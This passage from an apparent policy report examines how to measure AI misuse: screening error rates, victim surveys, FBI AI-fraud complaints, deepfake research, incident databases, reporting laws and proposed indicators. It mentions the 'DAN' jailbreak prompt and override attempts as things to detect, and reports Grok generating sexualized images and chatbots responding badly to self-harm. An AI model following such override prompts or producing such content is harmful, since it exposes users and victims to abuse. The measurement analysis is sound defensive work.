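OpenAI makes the same point about its own estimates with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the sample of Grok conversations, the AI model wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the conversations that were not abusive, but 58% of its flags were still right because abuse was fairly common. If only one conversation in 10,000 had been abusive, the same error rate would have produced about 230 false flags for every real case.

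For common harms, a company can correct for false flags without knowing which ones are false. If *m* is the share of users that the screen flags, *f* is the share of harmless users that it wrongly flags and *s* is the share of harmful users that it catches, then:

True rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the screen flags 0.248% of users, with *f* at 0.1% and *s* at 99%, the true rate is about 0.15%. The company can estimate *f* and *s* by having people check a sample of flagged and unflagged users.

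The correction fails for the 120 attackers because the company would have to know *f* almost perfectly. If the true error rate were 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the screen would flag an extra 12,000 harmless people, 100 times the number of attackers the company was trying to estimate. False flags would outnumber real ones unless the screen wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless user in ten million.

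Such a screen could still help prevent attacks. Reviewing each of the 1.2 million flags for five minutes would take 100,000 hours, or about 55 people working full time for a year, which a large company could afford. If the reviewers were as accurate as the screen and their mistakes were unrelated to the screen's, they would be left with about 118 dangerous people and 1,200 harmless ones, so about one in 11 of those still flagged would be dangerous.

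In practice, the filter's mistakes and the reviewers' mistakes would be related. If the filter wrongly flags a thriller writer's chapters, a tired reviewer could make the same mistake, and both could miss an attacker who speaks in hints. If the screen ran every week and flagged different people each time, the company would need 52 times as many reviewers. It would also have to decide what to do about the 1,200 harmless people, since a visit from armed police can itself be dangerous.

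A company could therefore have good reason to run the screen and still learn very little from it about the number of attackers. If the number of people planning attacks doubled from 120 to 240, flags would rise by 119, from about 1,200,119 to 1,200,238. An ordinary change in the number of people writing crime novels would hide that increase.

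## What victims' reports and incident databases add

Victims can report harm even if no AI company has noticed the person who caused it. A pupil may know that classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, and a pensioner knows that his savings are gone. But victims often can't tell whether the culprit used AI, or which system.

### Crimes that nobody reports

Police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer discovered. Victim surveys ask a random sample of people what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police. The US survey for 2024 found 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, and victims said that the police knew about almost half of them (11.2 per 1,000), according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025).

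The share reported to police also varied by crime, from 73% of robberies to 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. If the two crimes were equally common, police would hear about three robberies for every rape or sexual assault. The strong claim about AI misuse depends on a similar imbalance, in which gangs are more likely to be detected, just as robberies are more likely to be reported.

Fraud victims are even less likely to report the crime. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimated from the Crime Survey for England and Wales that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, 31% more than the year before. *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million* reports that police-recorded fraud rose by only 1%, to 1.2 million. Anyone who followed only the police figures would have thought that fraud had hardly changed. Victims reported one fraud in eight to the police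 or Action Fraud, the national reporting centre. That is only about half a million frauds, so the police total must include other cases, probably ones that banks and businesses passed on.

The ONS calls police figures "better indicators of police activity than crime trends", which would also be a fair description of a count of bans. A change in recording can also interrupt a series. In one bulletin, the ONS published no recorded fraud figures while police reconciled the old Action Fraud data with data from its replacement, but the survey estimates continued. But the ONS says that neither source gives a complete count. Surveys can't interview murder victims, and a sample of households will contain few victims of any rare crime.

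### Children in sexual deepfakes

The largest survey figure on sexual deepfakes comes from UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026). With the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, UNICEF surveyed households in 11 countries, using samples meant to represent each country. Interviewers spoke to one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or carer per household. The results imply that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this happened to one child in 25.

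The 1.2 million is a projection from the samples, not a count of children who came forward. If one country's survey reached 1,000 children, one in 25 would be 40 of them, and chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 3% to 5%. Children can report only the pictures they know about, and some may not have wanted to mention them while a parent was taking part. Others may have counted pictures made with ordinary editing software. The undercount seems likely to be larger than the overcount, so the true number is probably higher.

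The survey doesn't show how many people made the pictures. One pupil might have made pictures of 30 classmates, or 30 pupils might have made one each.

Hotlines count material instead of victims. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove child abuse images online. Its analysts assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. More thorough searching is unlikely to explain such a large increase by itself. But one offender with a good video generator could make hundreds of files in a week, so the number of offenders may have grown far less. The figures also leave out much of what circulates in encrypted groups, because the IWF mainly sees the open web and material that people in Britain report.

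NCMEC, the US hotline that receives the AI companies' reports, also receives cases that begin with a victim's report. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more than 75,000 complaints of sextortion, which typically involves a threat to release sexual images of the victim. It passed more than 5,700 complaints involving minors to NCMEC, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million*. Those figures don't separate fake images from real ones.

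Victim counts can differ widely even for a well-known case. Raza describes the 2024 deepfake scandal in South Korean schools as involving more than 500 schools and thousands of victims. A newspaper report that Raza cites gives the education ministry's count for that year as 799 students and 31 teachers. The ministry may have counted only the victims whose schools reported them. More than 80% of the suspects police identified were minors, which is consistent with classmates acting without any organisation, although teenagers may also be easier to catch than adults.

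### Fraud complaints that mention AI

In its report on 2025, the FBI gave AI a category of its own for the first time. The totals come from PPC Land's summary, and the averages follow from them:

| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud that mentioned AI | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,000 |
| Other complaints that mentioned AI | 18,008 | $261 million | $14,500 |
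| All complaints that mentioned AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $40,000 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

The harm is unevenly spread. Investment fraud made up a fifth of the AI complaints but 71% of the losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI complaints and lost 39% of the money.

The FBI counted a complaint as AI-related only when the person complaining mentioned AI. By that count, AI played a part in about 7% of investment fraud losses. But the FBI says that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams". Someone who writes to a stranger for months has no way of knowing that a chatbot wrote the replies. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% didn't even know they were being cheated.

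Some labels are probably wrong in the other direction. A man who put his money into a fake "AI trading" fund would mention AI in his complaint, even if the swindler never used it.

The number of complaints labelled as involving AI can also rise while fraud falls. Suppose criminals use AI to cheat 100,000 people in one year, one victim in 20 complains, and one complaint in five mentions AI. The FBI would record 1,000 AI-related complaints. If the number of victims falls to 75,000 the next year and one in 20 still complains, but two complaints in five mention AI because more victims recognise it, the FBI would record 1,500.

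The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for victims who never complain. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the group estimated total losses at about seven times what people had reported to the FBI. Its figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have used one multiplier throughout. A single multiplier may correct for victims who never complained, but it can't correct for those who complained without realising that AI was involved.

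The right multiplier for estimating victims from complaints is uncertain. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites older US surveys in which only 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. At that rate, 22,364 complaints would imply about 466,000 victims. Multiplying the losses by 20 as well would probably exaggerate them, because people who lose their savings have more reason to complain than people who lose $50.

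A large number of victims doesn't imply a large number of unconnected criminals. Cryptocurrency investment fraud drew 61,559 complaints in 2025, and the FBI attributes much of it to organised enterprises in Southeast Asia that run scam compounds with forced labour. Complaint data are good evidence for the weak claim, that enforcement counts don't measure harm. They are little help in testing the strong claim, that the harm comes from many unconnected criminals, because a victim rarely knows whether the scammer belongs to a gang.

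### The threats researchers prepared for

Threat reports favour novel cases, and Raza argues that academic research on deepfakes has a similar bias. Raza sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of these, 389 dealt with a specific one:

| Threat | Papers |
|---|---|
| Fake video of public figures | 276 |
| Cloned voices and other synthetic speech | 111 |
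| Sexual images made by peers | 1 |
| Fakes passed around in messaging apps | 1 |
| Fakes in live calls or streams | 0 |

Most of the research on voices used recordings, so it was of little help to a mother deciding during a phone call whether the caller was really her son. Raza found no documented case in the major elections of 2024 in which a deepfake video decided the result, although many researchers had expected such a disaster. Harm from sexual images, scam calls and fraud did grow.

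Raza offers three reasons why research didn't focus on where the harm was occurring. Reviewers find it easier to judge a paper that uses a familiar test set, and 10 of the 13 best-known sets contain faces of public figures or actors. Researchers can't legally collect or share abuse images of children. One fake video of a president also gets more attention than a thousand fake pictures of pupils.

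The research may have prevented the election disaster. Raza replies that journalists and ordinary users exposed most of the election fakes, and that no public record shows detectors suppressing others on a large scale. That is a fair answer, though platforms might have removed fake videos without disclosing it.

The count of papers is rough. Raza sorted them with a keyword program and did not check its results against papers classified by hand. In Raza's worst case, the share on public figures falls from 71% to about half. The collection also contains few papers from security and human-computer interaction conferences, where more of the work on sexual images appears. But two papers out of 389 is so few that these problems probably don't change the main finding.

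The harm side of the comparison is weaker. The IWF's videos don't come with a record of who made them, so they can't show that peers were responsible. Raza also writes that FBI complaints involving synthetic media grew more than tenfold over several years, but according to PPC Land, the FBI did not track AI in 2024, so the claim needs another source before anyone relies on it. Researchers may have neglected common harms, but not every harm they neglected is diffuse. One of Raza's main examples, the theft of $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by criminals who faked a video call, was a single large crime.

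### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI harm from the news. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit articles, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers them automatically. When Mengesha and colleagues examined them, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to an incident.

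A case must pass six steps to enter an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and record it. Someone must then report it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, one in 64 would get in. A shocking answer from an American chatbot has a good chance of getting in, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has almost none.

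The same event can also appear many times. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles over only four days, so a lawsuit that stays in the news for months can be counted as several incidents.

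They also object that raw counts mix up three things: how often people report harm, how many people use AI, and how dangerous each use is. Their framework starts with a precise question, in the form "among these people who are exposed in this way, how many suffer this harm in a year?" It then compares two trends:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
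| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

The main worked example is about conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This is harm to the user rather than misuse, but it illustrates the method. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimate that those in which the chatbot responded badly rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while falling from 60% to 33% of the total. They class the trend as "mitigating", though they calculate only a 59% probability that this label is correct.

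The totals are unreliable because they are based on failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. If chatbots fail a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, both totals are ten times too high. The direction of the trend is more reliable, because overestimating by the same factor in both years doesn't change it.

The method mostly fails for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or in deepfake investment scams. Nobody records how many people a scammer tried and failed to deceive, so there is no measure of exposure.

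Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events involving AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or sending email. They warn that none of the registry's counts estimates incidence or prevalence. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved actual harm. That share rises to 31% without one security researcher's website, which supplied many of the demonstrations, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Because the share depends so much on which sources are included, it doesn't measure the chance that an agent will do harm. The registry also counts a campaign as one record whether it has one victim or 10,000, just as threat reports do with operations.

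The team's employer sells security products for agents, so it has some interest in drawing attention to agents' failures. The registry is still useful for finding kinds of failure that tests have missed. It includes 92 safety failures that no attacker provoked, whereas one popular set of 1,054 tests covered only attacks. However, it excludes deepfakes, so it misses the most common harms between classmates.

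### Half a million complaints on Reddit

People post online about many harms that no journalist would cover. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and their colleagues at Google used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They found 575,000 about AI harms and sorted these into 12 categories.

The posts describe experiences that incident databases would probably miss. Delivery drivers complained about algorithms that set their pay, and people grieved for AI companions that a company had changed or shut down. Some people wrote that others had targeted them with fake sexual images after a popular AI tool added a feature for undressing people in photographs. Such posts can give early warning of a new kind of abuse, even when each writer assumes their case is isolated.

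But the 575,000 posts are not a count of victims. User frustration, a category that includes annoyance at subscription prices, covers 45% of the posts, though a post could belong to several categories. Some writers described a fear rather than an event. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and more often American than the general public. The number of posts grew as more people used AI, so the rise doesn't show that AI became more harmful.

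The filter also made mistakes. The researchers checked 50 posts it had selected and 50 it had rejected, and their results imply that 35 of the selected posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harm. They conclude that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts. That figure holds for a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, but the filter had rejected about nine posts in ten. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed roughly 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80%. Both percentages are weakly supported because they depend on the single relevant post found among the 50 rejected ones.

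### What the law requires companies to report

Some governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, which could eventually provide better data than news reports do. Most of these rules are better suited to disasters than to harm that builds up slowly.

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues summarise its reporting duty as covering catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, with no requirement to publish the reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If unconnected scammers used a model to take $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, they would steal $2 billion in total, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The incident must also involve one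 of a few listed dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. Ordinary fraud directed by a person would not count, even if one gang took all the money.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. Its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, serious harm to one person's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single stabbing could qualify if a covered system contributed to it. The duty to report falls on companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems and on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so the maker of a small deepfake app may not have to report. Each case also has to be serious by itself. The 50,000 fake letters that ruin a public consultation would probably not be reported, because no single letter does serious harm.

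Thresholds like these make sense for emergencies, because an official who needs to hear about a stolen model within days would not want to sort through 200,000 fraud reports first. But a great deal of harm could still occur in a year without any reports under SB 53.

The EU also requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful models to keep collecting and analysing data after release. This requirement suits diffuse harm better, because a company could use the data to track the rate of a common harm from year to year. According to Mengesha and colleagues, though, neither the AI Act nor its code of practice specifies how to analyse the data, and nobody has to combine or publish the incident reports that different authorities receive.

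### Estimating unseen cases from overlapping lists

Researchers can sometimes compare two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose a hotline knows of 300 pupils in a city who were in sexual deepfakes last year, the police know of 200, and 20 pupils are on both lists. The hotline knew about 20 of the 200 police cases, or 10%. If it also knew about 10% of all cases, its 300 cases imply a total of 3,000:

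300 × 200 / 20 = 3,000

The two lists contain 480 different pupils, so about 2,520 would be on neither. Only 20 pupils are on both lists, so chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 2,000 to nearly 5,000.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same city, period and kind of case, and that the analyst can match the names correctly. If the hotline uses nicknames and the police use legal names, the analyst will miss some matches, and the estimate will be too high.

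It also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Often they aren't. If the hotline advises callers to go to the police, more pupils will be on both lists. With an overlap of 60 instead of 20, the estimate would fall to 1,000, even if the true total were still 3,000. If victims tend to choose one or the other, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. An overlap of five would give 12,000.

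Lists can be statistically dependent even if the organisations that keep them have no contact. A pupil whose picture reached the whole school is more likely to contact both the hotline and the police than one whose picture stayed in a small chat group, so the estimate would leave out many of the less widely known cases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on the news, so comparing them would probably produce a total that is much too low.

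Kumar and colleagues had 602 candidate records for their registry and merged 115 duplicates. They point out that these duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the registry's sources overlapped and were not random samples.

Comparing more lists would not find cases that have no chance of being on any list. If a woman never learns that a chatbot wrote her suitor's letters, neither the police nor a hotline can record her as a victim of AI fraud. Investigators could still count her as a fraud victim, but to learn that AI was involved they would need evidence such as the scammer's devices or the records of the company whose model he used.

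## What alternative indicators would need to track

A company can easily count its bans because it issued them. Learning whether people are doing less harm with AI would also require separate measures of the misuse that no company stopped, its effect on victims, and what banned users did next.

The eight indicators in the table are proposals, and no AI company publishes all of them. "Rare" refers to severe acts such as bombings, "common" to moderate harms such as sexual deepfakes of classmates, and "tiny" to contributions that matter only when added together, such as fake letters to a public consultation.

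| Indicator | Unit and denominator | Data, and who could produce it | Suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans by reason | Accounts banned for each reason, per million active accounts | The company's enforcement records | Common | Leaves out everyone the company missed |
| Prevalence of harmful use | Share of users or conversations, with an error range | Random samples, drawn by the company or, for public output, by outsiders | Common, tiny | Too imprecise for very rare harms; misses harm that the text doesn't reveal |
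| Severity-weighted harm | Losses and injuries, per 100,000 people at risk per year | Victim surveys and police or hospital records, combined by a statistics office | Common, rare | Victims may not know that AI played a part; the weights are debatable |
| Concentration of harm | Share of harmful cases from the top 1% of harmful accounts | Company logs, or public posts that researchers collect | Common | One person may hold many accounts |
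| What follows a ban | Returns, moves to other services and later offences, per 1,000 users banned for the same reason | Company, court and other providers' records, matched by an independent team | Rare, common | Misses undetected returns; intrudes on privacy |
| Time from warning to action | Days from first flag to each action, and share of flagged cases still open | The company's case records | Rare | Leaves out people nobody flagged |
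| Shared methods | Share of harmful requests that reuse wording from unconnected accounts | Company logs, plus researchers who watch forums | All three | Misses reworded requests |
| Overlap between providers | Share of one provider's cases that another also found | Matched records, held by a regulator or other trusted body | Common | Sensitive to matching errors and shared tips |

### Bans by reason and prevalence

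Anthropic could start by splitting its ban total into categories it already uses. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) sorts its cases into seven areas, including scams and fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons. The company would need to add categories for harassment and sexual images, and a separate one for people banned only for using Claude from an unsupported country. Readers could then see whether the jump to 11.4 million bans had anything to do with harm.

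The figures should also include actions short of a ban. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools and support*, published in November 2026, announces interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. If a warning persuades a man to stop looking for abuse images, OpenAI may never have to ban him.

Prevalence estimates need an error range because automatic detectors are often wrong. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) measures how often people are hostile to chatbots or try to override their rules. A word list and an automatic moderation tool together flagged 3.00% of users' messages. After the researchers estimated how many flags were correct, the rate fell to 0.90%, with a range of 0.82% to 0.99%. Publishing the first figure would have overstated the problem more than threefold. Even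 the corrected range is too narrow, because the correction removes false flags but doesn't add the messages that both detectors missed.

A large company could afford to review a random sample of conversations. Reading 10,000 a month at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or about three full-time staff. For a harm found in 1% of conversations, the sample would give a range of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. The maker of a small deepfake app might struggle to pay for three extra staff and has little reason to look for harm, but a regulator could require it to send a sample to an outside laboratory.

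### Severity and expected harm

AI companies usually decide when a model needs stronger safeguards by testing what it can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that these "capability thresholds" stand in for risk without stating how likely or how severe the harm would be. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose to base misuse thresholds on expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate:

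Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The formula then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. Small crimes matter under this formula if there are enough of them. A million scam emails with a 1% success rate and an average loss of $1,000 cause $10 million in expected damage. One attack on a power company with a 0.5% chance of causing $2 billion in damage has the same expected damage. California's SB 53 could apply only to the power company attack, because the law sets its damage threshold for a single incident.

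In an illustrative model by Anterola and colleagues, public access to an AI system as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of harm a year. About 73% of this comes from phishing, ordinary malware and other cheap attacks. This gives only limited support for tracking diffuse harm, because they chose the inputs themselves and say that the dominance of cheap attacks is a modelling choice. They also left out AI's help to defenders, which they expect to be most advanced against these attacks. If defenders cancelled half the harm from cheap attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. The team found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons.

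The proposal is also designed for decisions about access to a model, so it doesn't track what people later do with the model. A model reaches the lowest trigger for extra safeguards if it can complete a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. That test result would not change if criminals doubled their use of the same model.

To follow actual harm, a statistics office could use the same multiplication with measured losses in place of estimates. It could add a few questions about AI to a crime survey that it already runs. Losses in money are easy to add up, but comparing a death with a deepfake requires a judgement about how much worse one is than the other, and the trend can depend on it:

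| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2 | 1 |
| Deepfake victims | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Total if a death counts as 5,000 deepfakes | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| Total if a death counts as 3,000 deepfakes | 16,000 | 17,000 |

Harm falls with the first weight and rises with the second. The office should therefore publish the separate counts beside any weighted total, so readers can apply their own weights.

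### A worked example of concentration

For example, among the Grok cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed in early 2026, the nine most active accounts, about 1% of the 839 responsible, produced 20% of the 1,526 cases. The top 1% share was therefore 20%. It would have been 1% if every account had made the same number of images.

The share of cases that come from the top 1% of accounts depends heavily on which group the 1% is taken from. The 839 harmful accounts were 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had asked Grok for an image, a group of about 20,000. The top 1% of that group is 200 accounts and would include all 170 repeat offenders and 30 of the people with one case each. Together they made 887 cases, or 58% of the total, compared with 20% for the top 1% of harmful accounts. Both figures are correct, and a company that wanted to blame a few bad users could choose the 58%. The proposal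 uses harmful accounts so that the number of harmless users doesn't affect the result.

Better detection can also change the share of harm that comes from the top 1% of accounts. Suppose a company knows of 1,000 harmful accounts, of which ten made 30 images each and the rest made one each. The top 1% made 300 of the 1,290 images, or 23%. A new filter then finds another 1,000 accounts with one image each. The top 1% is now 20 accounts with 310 of 2,290 images, or 14%. Harm looks much less concentrated, although nobody has behaved differently. The company could avoid this by checking everything done by a random sample of all accounts, but the sample would have to be very large to include many of the heaviest users.

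Some accounts cause a lot of harm because they are very active. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that ten accounts wrote 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious content. The account with the most harmful posts wrote 22,447 of them, but these were only 35% of its output, compared with 63% to 65% for the next six. A company should therefore publish its top accounts' share of all use alongside their share of harm.

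A high share of harm from a few people suggests that investigators could achieve a lot by stopping them, while a low share favours changing the model or the rules for everybody. Some cases fall in between. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that toxicity on Twitter was unevenly spread, but that a significant fraction of users had written at least some highly toxic tweets. The Grok figures show a similar pattern.

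### What happens after a ban

OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. It doesn't say how often this works. Dukić and colleagues argue that in the most serious cases, closing an account without doing anything else can be "harm deferral rather than harm reduction", because the user can go to another chatbot.

A company could take everyone it banned for the same reason in one quarter and report how many had returned after 30 days and after a year. It could count only the returns it detects, so its reported return rate would fall to zero if it stopped looking.

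Test accounts could help correct for this. Staff or outside testers would break a rule in a controlled way, get banned and try to come back. If the company catches 30 of 100 testers who return, and 600 real returners among 10,000 banned users, the true number of returners is probably nearer 2,000, or 20% of those banned. The estimate would be too low if real offenders hide better than testers, and too high if they are more careless.

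Moves to other services are harder to measure because no provider can see its rivals' users. An independent body could receive scrambled versions of email addresses or phone numbers from several companies, look for matches and publish only totals. Scrambling gives limited protection, since anyone with a list of likely phone numbers could scramble them the same way and compare the results. Matching would miss people who sign up elsewhere with new details.

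Measuring the third part, later harm, would require checking court and police records for people banned over violent conversations, as proposed earlier. Even that probably couldn't show whether bans prevent attacks. If one in 1,000 such users would attack somebody without a ban, researchers comparing 10,000 banned users with 10,000 similar users who kept their accounts would expect about ten attacks in the second group. If bans halved the risk, they would expect about five in the first group, and the difference between five and ten could easily be chance.

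Checking banned users against police records is the most intrusive part of the proposal. Someone who fears that a company will look him up may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and might lose a conversation that would have calmed him. The check should cover only bans for serious harm to others, and the team that matches the records should not pass individual results to the company or the police. If there are very few offenders, even a published total could identify someone. These limits reduce the objection but don't remove it, and a society could reasonably decide that this indicator isn't worth having.

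### Time from warning to action

A company can use its own records to measure how long it takes to act on users it flags as dangerous, but an average over completed cases would understate the delay. If it flags 100 users, acts on 60 within two days and never acts on the other 40, that average is two days or less. A better measure is the share of flagged cases still open after a week, a month and three months, because it counts the 40 cases the company never acted on.

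The company also needs to measure the time to human review, to a ban and to a police report separately. If it had tracked only the time to a ban, it would have recorded the Tumbler Ridge case as closed in June 2025. A decision not to refer a case to the police should also be recorded as closing it, since otherwise cases involving harmless jokes about murder would stay open indefinitely.

A company can easily game a time limit by banning people before anyone has read their conversations properly, or by setting its filter to flag fewer conversations. Publishing the share of bans reversed on appeal would help reveal hasty bans. To catch a weakened filter, auditors could run old test conversations through it each quarter and check that it still flags them.

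The same problem affects the other indicators. Measured prevalence falls if a company narrows its definition of harm, and measured concentration falls if it stops linking accounts that belong to one person. An outside body should therefore set the definitions. This wouldn't prevent all gaming, but a company would find it harder to improve several figures at once without reducing harm.

### Shared methods

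Copied wording is one sign that a method is spreading. In the study of users' hostility to chatbots, 37.4% of flagged messages exactly repeated an earlier flagged message. The 6,403 messages flagged as attempts to override a chatbot's rules contained only 2,199 different texts. One version of "DAN", a widely shared prompt that tells a chatbot to act as though it had no restrictions, appeared 191 times.

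A company should group nearly identical requests and count how many unconnected accounts use each version every week. Repeated text alone doesn't prove that a method has spread, because one person may paste the same prompt 50 times. Growth from three accounts to 300 in two weeks would be good evidence of copying. Detecting it would give the company a chance to make the model refuse that request before thousands more people try it.

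The measure works badly for short requests, because two pupils who both type "take her clothes off" may not have seen the same guide. It also misses people who ask another AI model to reword a prompt before they use it. Researchers who watch the forums where people exchange guides could find some of these methods, but not those shared only in private chat groups.

Publishing a successful prompt would advertise it, so the public figures should include only the number of fast-spreading methods and how long each took to block. Companies could share the prompts' wording privately. OpenAI has accepted a similar trade-off in ChatGPT. Rijo reports that it will soon give all users less detail about past mass attacks. Detection rates need the same care, because announcing that a company caught 60% of ransomware writers but 3% of stalkers would encourage some stalkers. A regulator could see the exact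 rates and publish broad ranges after a delay.

### Overlap between providers

OpenAI notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. If two providers compared their cases, each could count those it had missed and the other had caught. The overlap between their lists might also give a rough estimate of how many threat actors use both services.

Tips between the companies would inflate the overlap and make the total estimated from it too low, so each company would have to record where a case came from and leave out cases that began with a tip from the other. People who use only one service would also have to be estimated separately.

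Sharing names creates a risk of false suspicion. A novelist whom one company bans by mistake could lose access to every major chatbot in a day, and might have to appeal to each company separately. Whether or not the Brazilian farmer was guilty, his 54 days in custody show how much worse the consequences can be when information reaches the police. Records matched for statistics should therefore not be used for enforcement. Tips about urgent threats could go through a separate channel where the receiving company checks the evidence itself.

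### Two cases

The set would have performed very differently in the Tumbler Ridge shooting and in the wave of sexual images from Grok:

| Indicator | Tumbler Ridge | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Bans by reason | One more ban, June 2025 | Only if X banned users |
| Prevalence | No visible change | Sharp rise by early January 2026 |
| Severity-weighted harm | Eight deaths and 27 injuries, February 2026 | After a survey, probably months later |
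| Concentration of harm | Nothing useful | Measurable from early January 2026 |
| What follows a ban | A known return, but only after the shooting | Only if X banned users |
| Time from warning to action | A ban without a police referral, June 2025 | Eight days from the surge to X's first limits |
| Shared methods | No known change | Copied requests in early January 2026 |
| Overlap between providers | Only if another provider had flagged her | Probably little, since the requests were on X |

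No statistic would have predicted the shooting. Before February 2026, the attacker would have been counted only as one of the users OpenAI had banned for violence but not reported to the police. Publishing the number of such users could still have helped. If OpenAI had announced in the autumn of 2025 that it had banned, say, 500 people for violent conversations and told the police about ten, ministers and the public could have questioned its threshold for reporting users before anyone died. A test of how often banned users got back in might also have exposed the weakness that let her return. It is impossible to know whether either measure would have saved anyone.

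A random sample of Grok's images would have given a clear warning within days, as one taken outside the company did. On 5 January 2026, three days before X limited image generation, the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). It had analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Measured every day, that share would have shown a sudden change, although, like CCDH's 65%, it isn't a rate of abuse.

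A figure published twice a year would have been much less useful. Suppose 40% of images were abusive for ten days and 3% were abusive on the other 171 days of the half-year, with the same number of images each day. The average would be 5%, and readers would see it in July at the earliest. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, which can't detect a spike that reverses within the period it covers. Common harms need daily or weekly figures. For violence, weekly figures would mostly be noise, and researchers would probably learn more from a yearly review of individual cases.

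### What companies could publish now

A large AI company could publish bans by reason, the prevalence of common harms, concentration and response times from records it already holds. It could also report how often it detects banned users returning. None of this requires a new law or another firm's data. OpenAI already reports government requests for user data by type, with 620 for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, so it can evidently publish sensitive figures this way. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, would be a natural place to do the same for violence.

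Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precise question, which could help companies define what they are counting. Under their method, the analyst gives no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. For harms that a company can't measure, that would be better than reporting zero. But the method's four labels, such as "mitigating", describe only the direction of a trend, so companies would also have to report the amount of harm.

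Measuring harm to victims, later offences and moves between services requires outside data. A regulator would have to make rival companies take part, set common definitions and protect the matched records. Dukić and colleagues want the British government to require providers to monitor privacy-protected samples of real conversations and to give independent auditors a legal basis for testing high-risk systems. They also want companies to have ways of helping people who cause concern but pose no imminent danger. Those measures would improve the evidence on extremism, but a sample of one provider's conversations can't show what a banned user does on another service or how many people a scammer has defrauded.

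No provider can calculate any of these figures for a model that someone runs on a private computer. Researchers could still watch forums for shared methods, and statistics offices could survey victims.
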